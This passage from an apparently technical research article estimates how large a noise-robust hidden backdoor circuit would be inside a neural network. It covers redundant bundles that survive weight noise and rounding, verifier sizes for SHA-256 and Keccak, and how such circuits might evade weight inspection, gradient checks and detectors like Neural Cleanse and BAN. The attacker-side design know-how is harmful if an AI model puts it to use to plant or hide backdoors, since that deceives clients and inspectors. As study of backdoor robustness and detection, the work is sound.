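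With N = 20, the probability that this happens anywhere in the circuit on one given input is about 4 in 100,000. For the union bound to give a similar probability that it happens on any of the 2^256 inputs, N has to be about 255. Each additional input bit adds almost one line to every bundle.

The union bound is very loose in this example. A two-input gate can receive only four patterns, however many bits the whole circuit reads. A gate is defective if it is wrong on at least one of them. Three of the patterns are close to the threshold, so a gate is defective with probability at most 3 × 0.195%, or about 0.6%. The noise draw, not the input, determines which gates are defective, so if no bundle has more than a fifth of its gates defective, the circuit is right on every input.

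| Requirement | Method | Lines per bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one given input | Direct calculation | 20 |
| Right on all 2^256 inputs | Union bound over inputs | 255 |
| Right on all 2^256 inputs | Counting defective gates | 30 |

In each row, the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000. The last row would be the same for a circuit that reads a million bits if it still had 100,000 gates.

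Counting the wrong lines is enough here because each restoring neuron reads the whole bundle. If each read only three lines, as in von Neumann's design, some inputs might put the wrong lines where they outvote the right ones. The designer would then need wiring that works for every arrangement of wrong lines, or would have to use the union bound. The example also assumes that the noise affects only the circuit's own connections and doesn't create new ones with the host network.

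Defective gates fit an error model between random and deliberate faults. In this model, described in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, gates fail at random, but an adversary may control what the failed gates output. A circuit that is reliable in this model can also tolerate defective gates whose mistakes depend on the input. The networks of Berman, Parberry and Schnitger have this kind of protection.

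An attacker may not need the stronger requirement, because they choose a trigger without knowing the noise, and reliability on a given input is then enough for most triggers to work. The requirement matters more when someone chooses inputs after studying the noisy network, because they can look for the rare inputs on which it fails.

### Rounding copied gates

Rounding is deterministic, so copies of a gate that start with the same weights still have the same weights after the developer rounds them in the same way. On any given input the copies are all correct or all wrong, so a vote among a thousand of them gives the same answer as one copy.

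Rounding often does no harm to a simple circuit in the first place. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups and stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, to be multiplied by the group's scale, which is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. If a group contains only weights of −1, 0 and 1, the scale is 1/7 and the stored numbers are −7, 0 and 7, so multiplying by the scale gives back exactly the original weights.

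Sixteen evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 include both ends but not zero, so rounding to them would turn missing connections into weights of 0.067 or −0.067. The method that uses whole numbers from −7 to 7 avoids this because it uses only 15 of the 16 available values, and zero is one of them.

The scale becomes a problem when a gate shares its group with a much larger weight. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 10, so the scale is 10/7, or 1.43. Dividing a weight of 1 by the scale gives 0.7, which rounds to 1, so the stored weight becomes 1.43. This is harmless for a majority gate with a bias of 0, because all its weights grow by the same factor and the sign of the total stays the same.

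A gate with a nonzero bias may give the wrong output. For example, suppose a five-input AND gate has weights of 1 and a bias of −4, which the developer doesn't round. If four inputs are +1 and one is −1, the total should be 3 − 4 = −1. With weights of 1.43, it is 4.29 − 4 = 0.29, so the gate wrongly outputs +1. The table shows how the largest weight in the group affects both gates.

| Largest weight in the group | A weight of 1 becomes | Three-input majority gate | Five-input AND gate |
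|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 0.71 | Correct | Outputs −1 even if all inputs are +1 |
| 10 | 1.43 | Correct | Outputs +1 if only four inputs are +1 |
| 20 | 0 | Same output for every input | Outputs −1 for every input |

In the last row, a weight of 1 is 0.35 times the scale, so it rounds to zero. The same happens to every weight of 1 whose group contains a weight above 14.

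The hidden circuit can also damage the host network. If most of the host's weights in a group are around 0.05 and the hidden circuit adds a weight of 1, the scale becomes 1/7, or about 0.14, and the weights around 0.05 round to zero. A developer who compares the model's accuracy before and after rounding might notice the damage without knowing its cause.

Gates with very unequal weights can fail even if no other weights share their group. In the single gate that checks whether X ≥ Y for two four-bit numbers, the weights for X are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the method rounds halves away from zero, it stores them as 7, 4, 2 and 1. The largest weight now equals the sum of the other three, so the gate wrongly reports that 7 ≥ 8.

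Copies can help against rounding only if they round differently. A designer could build the same gate with different weights in each copy, but this does not guarantee that most copies are right. Some rounding methods choose randomly between the two nearest values. If they choose separately for each weight, the errors are fixed but independent, and voting can work again.

### Faults placed by an adversary

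The probability calculations no longer apply when someone chooses which gates fail. In von Neumann's model, a faulty gate outputs the wrong bit, so an adversary can defeat any circuit by making only its last gate faulty.

Kalai, Lewko and Rao point out in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* that even when errors are random, a circuit with many outputs is less likely to get all of them right. If each of m output gates fails independently with probability p, the probability that every output is right is at most (1 − p)^m. For 256 outputs and p = 0.001, that bound is 77%.

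*On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* (Kleitman et al., 1997) studies a milder kind of fault called a short circuit, in which a faulty gate outputs the value of one of its inputs. The gate's output is still correct if all its inputs agree, so a circuit can tolerate a fault in its last gate if that gate reads several copies of the answer.

A short-circuited AND gate can only turn a 0 into a 1, and a short-circuited OR gate can only turn a 1 into a 0. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (2018) uses this to show that if a formula tolerates faults in a certain fraction of the gates on every path from input to output, it also tolerates that many faulty AND gates plus the same number of faulty OR gates on each path.

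An example from Kalai and colleagues shows how a circuit can survive such faults. Their circuit computes x AND y with a tree of AND gates four layers deep, which has 15 gates and 16 inputs. Each input has a four-letter address, such as LLRL, that lists the left and right turns from the output to that input. Inputs with mostly L's in their address connect to x, those with mostly R's connect to y, and ties can go either way.

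This tree gives the right answer even if an adversary short-circuits one gate on every path. The only difficult case is when x and y differ. If x = 0 and y = 1, the answer should be 0. We can trace a path from the output gate to an input by turning left at every working gate and following the copied input at a faulty gate. This path meets at most one faulty gate, so it turns left at least three times and ends at x, which is 0. A working AND gate outputs 0 if either of its inputs is 0, and a faulty gate on the path copies the 0 it receives along the path. Every gate on the path therefore outputs 0, including the output gate. If y is the 0, the same argument works with right turns.

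The adversary can break more than half of the tree's gates without changing the answer. Each path passes through only one of the eight gates in the layer nearest the inputs, so all eight can be faulty at once.

Kleitman et al. showed how to make any circuit of L gates tolerate f short circuits anywhere, using at most on the order of fL + f^1.585 gates. As Kalai and colleagues explain, the method runs on the order of f copies of the circuit and takes their majority in a way that withstands the faults. For f = 100 and L = 100,000, the copies account for almost all of the gates. Kleitman et al. also proved that even a circuit for AND needs at least on the order of f log f / log log f gates to tolerate f faults. The number of gates must therefore grow slightly faster than the number of faults, so no circuit for AND can tolerate a constant fraction of faulty gates in arbitrary places.

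Kalai and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the number of faults on each path instead of the total. They can convert any formula into one that works even if just under 1/10 of the gates on every path are faulty, or just under 1/6 if gates may have three inputs. The adversary may choose the faults after seeing both the formula and its input.

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues turn the formula into a conversation between two people. Alice has an input for which the formula outputs 0, Omar has one for which it outputs 1, and they have to find a bit where their inputs differ. They start at the output gate and work back towards the input bits. At an AND gate, Alice names a branch that outputs 0 on her input, and at an OR gate, Omar names one that outputs 1 on his. A short circuit corresponds to a corrupted message that sends them down the wrong branch. Kalai and colleagues make the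 conversation resistant to such messages and then convert it back into a formula.

The size of the new formula is polynomial in the size of the old one, but it can still be enormous. A formula of depth d grows to depth 4d + 10f if it must tolerate f faulty AND gates and f faulty OR gates on each path. For d = 17, enough to combine 100,000 test results, and f = 5, the new depth is 118. A full tree of that depth has about 3 × 10^35 gates. *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (2018) defines the same kind of fault for circuits, which, unlike formulas, can reuse results instead of recomputing them.

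Some noisy neurons fail like short-circuited gates, which output one of their inputs. A majority gate with weight noise of s = 0.2 errs almost only on split votes, when even the wrong output matches one of the inputs. But noise can make a two-input AND gate with a bias of −1 output −1 when both inputs are +1, which a short circuit cannot do.

None of these constructions would protect a hidden circuit from a defender who has found it. The defender can set the weights leaving the circuit's last neuron to zero, and a deliberately placed fault of this kind defeats every circuit in von Neumann's model. Redundancy can protect the circuit only from damage done by a defender who doesn't know where the circuit is.

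## How large would a noise-robust hidden circuit be?

The size depends mostly on how large the noise is compared with the circuit's own weights. The calculations in this section derive sizes for toy circuits from the margin formula for threshold gates, and no experiment has tested them.

### A toy circuit under heavy noise

Suppose a hidden circuit consists of 100,000 three-input majority gates with weights of 1 and biases of 0. Bits are +1 or −1, and every weight and bias has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.5. When a gate's inputs split two to one, its margin is 1, and the combined noise from its three weights and bias also has a standard deviation of 1. The gate then outputs the wrong bit 16% of the time, so the circuit will almost certainly fail.

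Now replace each line with a bundle of r lines, and each gate with r neurons. Every neuron reads all the lines in its three input bundles, which gives it 3r weights. On a split vote, two bundles push the total one way and one pushes it the other way, so the margin is r. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only s√(3r + 1), because independent errors partly cancel. Each neuron is therefore wrong with probability:

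Q(r / (s√(3r + 1)))

| Lines per bundle (r) | Margin | Noise in the total | A neuron is wrong on a split vote | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 100,000 | 0.3 million |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.9% | 300,000 | 2.7 million |
| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 0.03% | 900,000 | 24 million |
| 21 | 21 | 4.0 | 0.000008% | 2.1 million | 132 million |

With 21 lines, a neuron fails about 8 times in 100 million. The circuit has 21 times as many neurons as before, and each has 21 times as many input lines, so the number of weights grows 441-fold. The number of layers stays the same because each neuron computes and restores in one step.

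### Outvoting a few wrong lines

Even with 21 lines per bundle, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the 2.1 million neurons is wrong on a given input. But one wrong neuron does almost no harm, because the neurons that take input from it still receive 20 correct lines from that bundle. Their total falls only from 21 to 19, and each one's chance of being wrong rises to about one in a million.

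The attacker can therefore use smaller bundles and accept some wrong lines. With nine lines, about 300 of the 900,000 neurons are wrong on a typical input if every vote is split. Errors become more likely as wrong lines accumulate in the two bundles that should win:

| Wrong lines in the two bundles | Total | Chance that a receiving neuron is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.4% |
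| 2 | 5 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 1 | 35% |

A bundle fails if at least five of its nine lines are wrong. If lines in different bundles go wrong independently, following these probabilities from layer to layer gives a failure rate of about 6 in a billion per bundle. The chance that at least one bundle fails on a given input is then about 0.06%. The last neuron has no copies, but it reads 27 lines and is wrong 0.03% of the time.

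Seven lines are too few, because about two bundles would fail on every input. Eleven lines reduce the failure rate to about 2 in 10 trillion per bundle.

A circuit that reuses intermediate results can have wrong lines in several related bundles at once, so nine lines per bundle may be too few. A more cautious calculation allows every bundle one wrong line, placed where it does the most harm, and counts a second as a failure, without assuming that bundles are independent. With 20 lines per bundle, the circuit's failure rate then stays below 1%. At nine to 20 lines per bundle, the toy circuit needs about 0.9 to 2 million neurons and 24 to 120 million weights.

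The input needs separate treatment because each bit arrives on a single line. A neuron that copies one bit is wrong 8% of the time at s = 0.5. The attacker can use 25 neurons to copy each bit, then nine more that each compute the majority of all 25 copies. For 1,000 input bits, this adds about 34,000 neurons and two layers.

### When margins are enough

With less noise, the circuit needs far fewer copies. The table uses the same assumptions as the nine-line estimate.

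| Noise (s) | Lines per bundle | Neurons | Weights | Chance that a bundle fails on a given input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.3 million | 3% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 300,000 | 2.7 million | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 500,000 | 7.5 million | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 900,000 | 24 million | 0.06% |

If the noise budget keeps s below about 0.096, the original circuit works at least 99% of the time without any copies, so the attacker needs no extra circuitry for robustness.

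If the noise is absolute, multiplying all the circuit's weights by 5.25 makes each gate as reliable as 21 copies would, without adding neurons. The host network also limits how large absolute noise can be. If most of the host's weights are around 0.05, noise of 0.5 would be ten times as large, and the host would almost certainly stop working. Redundancy becomes important if the noise is relative, or if the attacker keeps the circuit's weights as small as the host's to make them less conspicuous.

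These figures also ignore the absolute noise that reaches a neuron through unused connections. If the layers are fully connected and the previous one contains 1,000 gates, each neuron receives noise from 1,000 bundles instead of three. At s = 0.5, reducing a neuron's error rate to even 2.3% takes about 1,000 lines per bundle, or a million neurons in one layer. Weights of about 80 would protect the circuit without any copies, but they would be easy to notice.

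### Sparse wiring and extra layers

Von Neumann's wiring, with three inputs per neuron and separate restoring layers, uses far fewer weights than connecting each neuron to every line in its input bundles, for bundles of the same width. With 21 lines per bundle and one restoring layer, each original gate becomes 42 neurons with 126 weights, compared with 21 neurons and 1,323 weights when fully connected.

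But a neuron that reads only three lines still has a margin of 1, so sparse wiring needs wider bundles. At s = 0.2, such a neuron is wrong on 0.6% of split votes. Even with perfect restoring layers, each bundle would need seven lines to keep the toy circuit's failure rate below 1%. Each original gate would then require at least 14 neurons and 42 weights, compared with three neurons and 27 weights under full wiring.

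At s = 0.5, a three-input neuron is wrong on 16% of split votes, far above the limit of 1.97% that Roy and Beiu found for majority multiplexing. Their limit is too strict for weight noise, because a restoring neuron whose three inputs agree is wrong only 0.13% of the time, so adding restoring layers can help. If all votes in the computing layers are split, the average share of wrong lines keeps growing when each computing layer is followed by three or fewer restoring layers. With four, the share settles at about 4%, but they make the circuit five times as deep.

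Sparse wiring saves weights only when the bundles have to be wide anyway, for example because the circuit must work on every possible input. Even then it may save nothing, because a fully connected layer stores a number for every pair of neurons, including zeros for the missing connections.

Layers are often harder to obtain than weights. An attacker can widen a layer or use some of its existing neurons, but adding layers changes the architecture, which a client can easily check. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and large language models typically have on the order of 100, while cryptographic circuits are much deeper.

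### A hash function as a yardstick

Cryptographers publish gate-by-gate designs of standard functions for protocols in which several parties compute on secret data. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a collection by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, lists a circuit for the part of SHA-256 that processes one block of data, with 22,573 AND, 110,644 exclusive-or and 1,856 NOT gates. Its circuit for Keccak-f, the core of the newer SHA-3 standard, has 38,400 AND, 115,200 exclusive-or and 38,486 NOT gates.

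With majority gates, an AND takes one gate, an exclusive-or takes three gates in two layers, and a NOT takes none because a negative weight inverts a bit. At these counts, SHA-256 takes about 355,000 gates.

The published designs use few AND gates because those gates require the most resources in these protocols. In a neural network, however, exclusive-or gates require more neurons than AND gates. An older SHA-256 circuit in *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE* has four times as many AND gates as the newer one but only 42,029 exclusive-or gates. It would need about 217,000 majority gates, 39% fewer than the newer circuit.

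| Circuit | Majority gates | Neurons with nine lines per bundle | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy circuit | 100,000 | 0.9 million | 24 million |
| SHA-256, older design | 217,000 | 2.0 million | 53 million |
| SHA-256, newer design | 355,000 | 3.2 million | 86 million |
| Keccak-f | 384,000 | 3.5 million | 93 million |

The longest path through the newer SHA-256 circuit contains 1,607 AND gates. A direct translation into neurons would need well over 1,607 layers, because Archer and colleagues don't count exclusive-or gates in the depth. Tan and Chuang can use much smaller bundles by adding four restoring layers for each layer of gates, which would bring the total to more than 8,000.

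Keccak-f has only 24 AND gates on its longest path, one for each of its 24 rounds. But a bit also passes through about six exclusive-or gates per round, each of which takes two layers. That makes about 13 layers per round, or roughly 300 in total.

Neurons with more inputs can reduce the depth. In each round, every bit of Keccak-f depends on the parity of 11 bits. A first layer of 11 neurons can count how many of these bits are 1, and one neuron in a second layer can determine from their outputs whether the count is odd. The rest of the round takes two more layers, so the whole function fits into 96 layers. But neurons that read 11 bundles instead of three receive more noise, and their margin is no larger. To keep the same error rate, the bundles have to be about four times as wide, or up to seven times if the noise is relative and also affects the biases.

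The shallow signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed avoids most of the depth by putting a record of the computation into the input. For the newer SHA-256 circuit, a record of every gate's output would contain about 135,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so it couldn't hide such a record in its lowest-order bits.

### Comparison with current models

One hash is small compared with a large language model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion and a version of Google's Gemma 3 has 27 billion. Even the 132 million weights of the 21-line toy circuit would be 0.5% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.008% of the largest DeepSeek model. But the toy circuit would have about 12 times as many weights as ResNet-18, which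 has roughly 11 million.

A complete signature check is much larger than one hash. In Leslie Lamport's one-time signature scheme, one of the simplest, the verifier hashes the message and then 256 separate pieces of the signature. With the older SHA-256 design, this takes about 56 million majority gates if the message fits into one block. Without copies, the gates need about 170 million weights. At s = 0.5, bundles of 11 lines bring the total to about 610 million neurons and 20 billion weights. That is three quarters of the weights in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.3% of those in the largest DeepSeek model. The 256 hashes can run in parallel, so they add little depth. Other signature schemes may need fewer gates.

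Parameter counts also overstate how much room large models have for a hidden circuit. DeepSeek's largest model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, the unit of text it processes. A router sends each token to a few "experts", which are groups of neurons that handle only some of the tokens. A hidden circuit would have to sit in the parts that process every token, or in experts to which the router reliably sends the trigger.

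In a ReLU network, building each threshold gate from two neurons in a row would barely change the number of weights, but it would double the number of layers.

### Sharing neurons with other features

The calculations so far are for a hidden circuit with its own neurons. A trained network may not have many to spare, because networks can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "the text is in French") than they have neurons. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Reading one feature therefore also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

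*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can also compute this way. Their network calculates the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron reads a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of them are 1. To find A AND B, the network averages the neurons that read both.

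Suppose 20 neurons read both A and B. If A is 1 and B is 0, their average output should be 0. But if another feature, C, is also 1 and two of the 20 neurons read it, those two output 1 and the average rises to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. If five such features are active and each affects a different two neurons, the average reaches 0.5, which leaves no margin.

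The method therefore works only if few features are active at once. Interference would also build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer after each computing layer. A circuit with L layers of m lines, where at most k lines in each layer are 1 at once, becomes a network with 2L layers and a width proportional to m^(2/3) × k², apart from logarithmic factors. The network works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit this sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument for this result as a proof sketch and points out that the logarithmic factors can be enormous. The bound for a single layer of ANDs includes the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

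Cryptographic circuits are a poor fit for superposition because about half of the bits inside a hash function are 1 at any time. With m = 1,000 lines and k = 500 ones, m^(2/3) × k² is 25 million, while a layer without superposition would need only about 1,000 neurons.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a construction that computes exactly, so it can run for any number of layers without accumulating errors. It computes M pairwise ANDs with on the order of √M × log M neurons, but it assumes that at most two inputs are 1. Allowing up to k inputs to be 1 multiplies the number of neurons by about k × 2^k times a logarithmic factor, and k × 2^k is about 21 million for k = 20.

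They also proved that superposition reduces the number of neurons needed but not the number of parameters. A network that can be set to compute any list of M pairwise ANDs needs on the order of M log M bits of parameters. Shi and colleagues note that a network computing a single fixed function may need fewer. A signature check is a fixed function, so the theorem doesn't rule out a smaller circuit for it.

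None of these constructions allows for weight noise. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small network trained on the pairwise-AND task learns similar readout weights even if its first layer stays random. The exact values of the first-layer weights therefore matter little, as long as the readout weights fit them. An attacker has to choose the readout weights before the defender adds noise, so the readout weights will fit less well afterwards.

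Experiments with small trained networks also suggest that shared neurons give weaker signals. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over a network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. A later study traced its apparent advantage to a side effect of how the task was set up. When researchers removed this side effect and penalised large errors more heavily, the network learned to share neurons, with each function using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 functions. However, the outputs averaged about 81% of their proper size.

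An attacker can't count on finding unused neurons in an uncrowded network either. In the small networks studied in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), features shared neurons even when there were enough for each feature to have its own.

The toy circuit shows roughly how much larger interference would make a hidden circuit. Suppose host features shift every line that a neuron reads by 0.1 in the harmful direction. With nine lines per bundle, the margin falls from 9 to 6.3, and the neuron's error rate at s = 0.5 rises from 0.03% to 0.9%. All nine neurons in the bundle read the same shifted lines, so a vote among them can't remove the shift. To get back to 0.03%, the attacker needs 18 lines per bundle, which doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of weights.

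## Would redundancy make the hidden circuit easier to detect?

With nine lines per bundle, the toy circuit of 100,000 gates grows to 900,000 neurons and 24 million weights. Someone checking the model for a backdoor can query it or read its weights. Redundancy doesn't help a tester who only sends queries, and can make their job harder, but it leaves patterns in the weights and the neurons' outputs.

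### Testing with queries

If the redundant circuit gives the same output as the original on every input, it is exactly as hard to detect with queries.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of black-box undetectability assumes a verifier that accepts only valid signatures. Weight noise can make a few of the verifier's gates faulty, so that it computes a different function and may accept inputs that contain no valid signature. The proof doesn't cover these false activations.

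If a noisy model's hidden circuit falsely activates on one ordinary input in 10,000, the model's accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But a tester who submits 10,000 inputs has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false activation, and could recognise it by comparing the model's answers before and after the noise is added. Noise mostly changes answers the host network was unsure of, whereas a false activation can also change an answer it was confident in.

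Redundancy makes false activations rarer. Suppose the last gate reads three lines that all carry the correct value, "invalid". With noise of s = 0.5, it outputs "valid" in 0.13% of noisy networks. If it reads 27 lines instead, the same error requires noise ten standard deviations from its average, which practically never happens.

A tester who adapts each query to earlier answers can search for the circuit's mistakes, so the circuit should be correct on all inputs. In the earlier example with two-input gates and s = 0.2, meeting this requirement took 30 lines per bundle instead of 20. With 30 lines, the noisy verifier computes exactly the original function in more than 99.99% of noise draws, and for those draws the proof applies again.

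### Neurons that look alike

An inspector who can read the weights might first look for copies by comparing pairs of neurons. Their cosine similarity is 1 if their weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If two copies of a gate each read 27 lines with weights of 1, and their unused connections stay at zero, noise of s = 0.5 lowers their similarity from 1 to about 0.8. The similarity between unrelated neurons with 4,096 inputs typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

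Absolute noise hides copies better because it also adds noise to the unused connections, but this obscures the circuit's signals as well. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer with 1,000 gates, the attacker needed about 1,000 lines per bundle. Each neuron then has a million noisy weights, only 3,000 of which belong to the circuit, and the similarity between copies falls to 0.012. That is still 12 times the typical similarity between unrelated neurons with that many inputs, and the inspector has 1,000 copies of each gate to compare.

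An attacker could compute the same bit in several different ways so that the copies' weights don't match, but their outputs would still match, because a majority vote works only if most copies agree. Suppose a bit is 1 on half of the inputs, and two copies of it are each independently wrong 3% of the time. Their outputs then have a correlation of 0.88. Over 1,000 test inputs, unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 by chance. With simple repetition, more reliable copies correlate more strongly.

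Other error-correcting codes can avoid correlations between pairs of lines. If x and y are independent random bits, three lines that carry x, y and their exclusive-or are pairwise uncorrelated, although any two of them determine the third. An inspector would have to test groups of three to notice the redundancy, and larger groups for more complicated codes. But computing with such codes is harder than computing with bundles.

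Copies don't prove that a model contains a backdoor, because developers sometimes enlarge a trained network by duplicating neurons or whole blocks and then training it further. The copies usually drift apart during this training, but some similarity may remain.

### Neurons with only two output levels

The neurons of a hidden circuit output only two values, while most neurons in an ordinary network output a range of values. An inspector can run 1,000 ordinary inputs through the model and list the neurons that only ever output two values.

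Weight noise is fixed, so it doesn't blur these levels much. In the two-layer ReLU step described earlier, the noise shifts only the upper level, and by the same amount on every input.

Even a circuit without copies has this pattern. Redundancy only makes it more common, increasing the number of such neurons from 100,000 to 900,000. The pattern is less informative if the developer has also rounded the neurons' outputs to a few values, because ordinary neurons then have few levels too.

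### Large or regular weights

Multiplying the toy circuit's weights by 5.25 protects each gate against absolute noise as effectively as bundles of 21 lines do, but the two methods leave different traces.

Suppose the host network has 27 billion weights that follow a normal distribution, and the circuit's original weights are one standard deviation from zero. In the version with larger weights, 300,000 of the circuit's weights are 5.25 standard deviations from zero. A normal distribution would put only about 4,000 of the host's weights at least that far from zero, so the circuit's weights would be easy to notice. Real networks often have more extreme weights than a normal distribution predicts, which would hide some of the excess.

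With 21 lines per bundle, no weight is unusually large, but 132 million weights have the same absolute value. They form two sharp spikes in a histogram of the weights until noise spreads them out. Redundancy therefore lets the attacker avoid extreme weights, but it requires many more weights and neurons that resemble each other.

### A block with no effect on ordinary outputs

Removing the verifier does not change the network's output on ordinary inputs. An inspector can identify which neurons to remove by using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the output. On these inputs, the gradient is zero for all the verifier's weights.

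Ordinary networks also contain weights with zero gradients, often because they belong to ReLU neurons that always output 0. The verifier's neurons are more unusual because most of them keep switching between their two levels without affecting the output. Redundancy increases the number of these zero-gradient weights from 300,000 to 24 million.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final neuron that takes the majority of their outputs. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. The proof covers changes to one weight at a time, whereas weight noise changes all of them and can break two copies at once. The three identical copies would also be obvious to anyone who inspected the weights.

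A defender can also delete neurons that rarely respond to ordinary inputs. This would miss most of the verifier's neurons, because about half of the bits inside a hash function are 1. Neurons near the end of the verifier are more likely to be deleted. A neuron that takes the AND of ten test results, each true half the time, outputs 1 on only about one ordinary input in 1,000, and the last neuron never does. Deleting the last neuron disables the backdoor. Copies of these neurons offer no protection, because they are all inactive on the same inputs and would be deleted too.

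Redundancy helps the attacker if an inspector obtains an input with a working trigger. Without copies, the inspector can switch off one neuron at a time and see which ones stop the trigger from working, which soon maps much of the circuit. With bundles of copies, switching off a single neuron usually has no effect, unless it is the last neuron in the circuit.

### What published detectors look for

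Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change that sends many inputs to the same class, and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE looks for the trigger in the network's internal features instead of its inputs, and UNICORN combines the two approaches.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tests these three detectors on its own backdoor, which doesn't use an exact circuit. A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. The average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

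The signature backdoor should be even harder for such detectors to find, because no single change works on many inputs and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient search can find a working trigger. Redundancy doesn't change this. An inspector has to look for the circuit's structure instead of a trigger, and none of the detectors looks for duplicated gates, as Choudhary and colleagues describe them in their review.

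*BAN* (2024) instead proposes exposing a backdoor by activating it with adversarial neuron noise. Redundancy protects much less against this noise than against ordinary, random weight noise, because adversarial noise is chosen to have the greatest effect and the errors no longer cancel each other. The table applies the margin formula to the majority gates of the toy circuit.

| Lines per bundle | Random noise, s = 0.5: wrong on a split vote | Adversarial noise: error per weight that flips a split vote |
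|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.03% | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.000008% | 0.33 |

Using 21 lines instead of one reduces errors from random noise by a factor of about two million, but adversarial noise only has to be about 30% larger to cause an error. No number of lines raises the limit on tolerable adversarial noise above one third of a weight.

The right noise is hard to find. The gradient in the hidden circuit is zero until a gate flips, so it can't guide a gradient-based search. Adversarial noise can also change the answers of a clean network, so the detector has to distinguish that damage from a backdoor. That distinction is harder to make in the design by Goldwasser and colleagues, where the forced answer depends on a bit of the input, so activating the circuit doesn't push all inputs towards one class. These are deductions from how the circuit works, and testing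 *BAN* on an exact circuit would be more informative.

### Applying the same transformation to both models

Redundancy doesn't always make a backdoor easier to find. Suppose no efficient test can distinguish a clean circuit from a backdoored one, and a public, efficient procedure adds redundancy to either. If an efficient test could distinguish the redundant versions, an inspector could efficiently distinguish the originals by applying the procedure to them and running that test. This contradicts the assumption, so no efficient test can distinguish the redundant versions either.

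Goldwasser and colleagues use the same reasoning in one of their white-box proofs. They start with two kinds of random numbers that researchers believe no efficient test can tell apart. The same training procedure turns one kind into a clean network and the other into a backdoored one, so an efficient test that could tell the networks apart could also tell the random numbers apart.

The procedure must treat both circuits the same way. If it adds redundancy only to the backdoor, or relies on the backdoor's location, the argument fails. The developer therefore has to make the whole circuit redundant, not just the part that checks signatures.

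The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues meets this condition. It applies the same obfuscation to the clean and backdoored circuits, and the same conversion back into a network. The method it uses, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. A backdoored circuit computes a different function from a clean one, so the proof needs an intermediate step that uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

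1. The proof starts with the clean circuit, padded to the required size.
2. It adds a backdoor that opens only if the input contains a seed from which the generator produces a particular string. This string is random and twice as long as the seed, so almost certainly no such seed exists. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that one does is at most 2^(−128). The backdoor can then never open, so the circuit still computes the clean function, and obfuscation hides the difference.
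3. It replaces the random string with one that the generator really produced from a secret seed. The backdoor can now open, but no efficient test notices the replacement.

The real backdoor also requires a valid signature, so that someone who sees the seed in one triggered input cannot reuse it on others.

The conversion back into a network already contains some redundancy. The network reads bits from continuous inputs and can misread a number close to the boundary between two bit patterns, so it runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of input coordinates, and takes the median of the results. At least n + 2 of the copies, a majority, are far enough from every boundary, so the median is reliable. This redundancy protects against misread inputs, not weight noise. It doesn't reveal the backdoor because the clean network has the same copies.

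A developer could add protection against weight noise in the same way, by using a public procedure to replace every gate with a bundle. The developer would have to do this after obfuscation, because obfuscation is guaranteed to preserve what a circuit computes when all its gates work, but not its tolerance of faulty gates.

### What counts as a clean model

The argument shows only that the backdoored model looks like a clean model that went through the same procedure. In the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, the clean model is itself an obfuscated circuit written as a neural network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* criticises such clean models as contrived and very inefficient. A client who expected an ordinary trained network would find the obfuscated circuit suspicious even if it had no backdoor.

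Goldwasser and colleagues had also considered this kind of obfuscation, but thought it was too weak to give white-box undetectability for natural training methods. The two results are compatible because they compare the backdoored model with different clean models.

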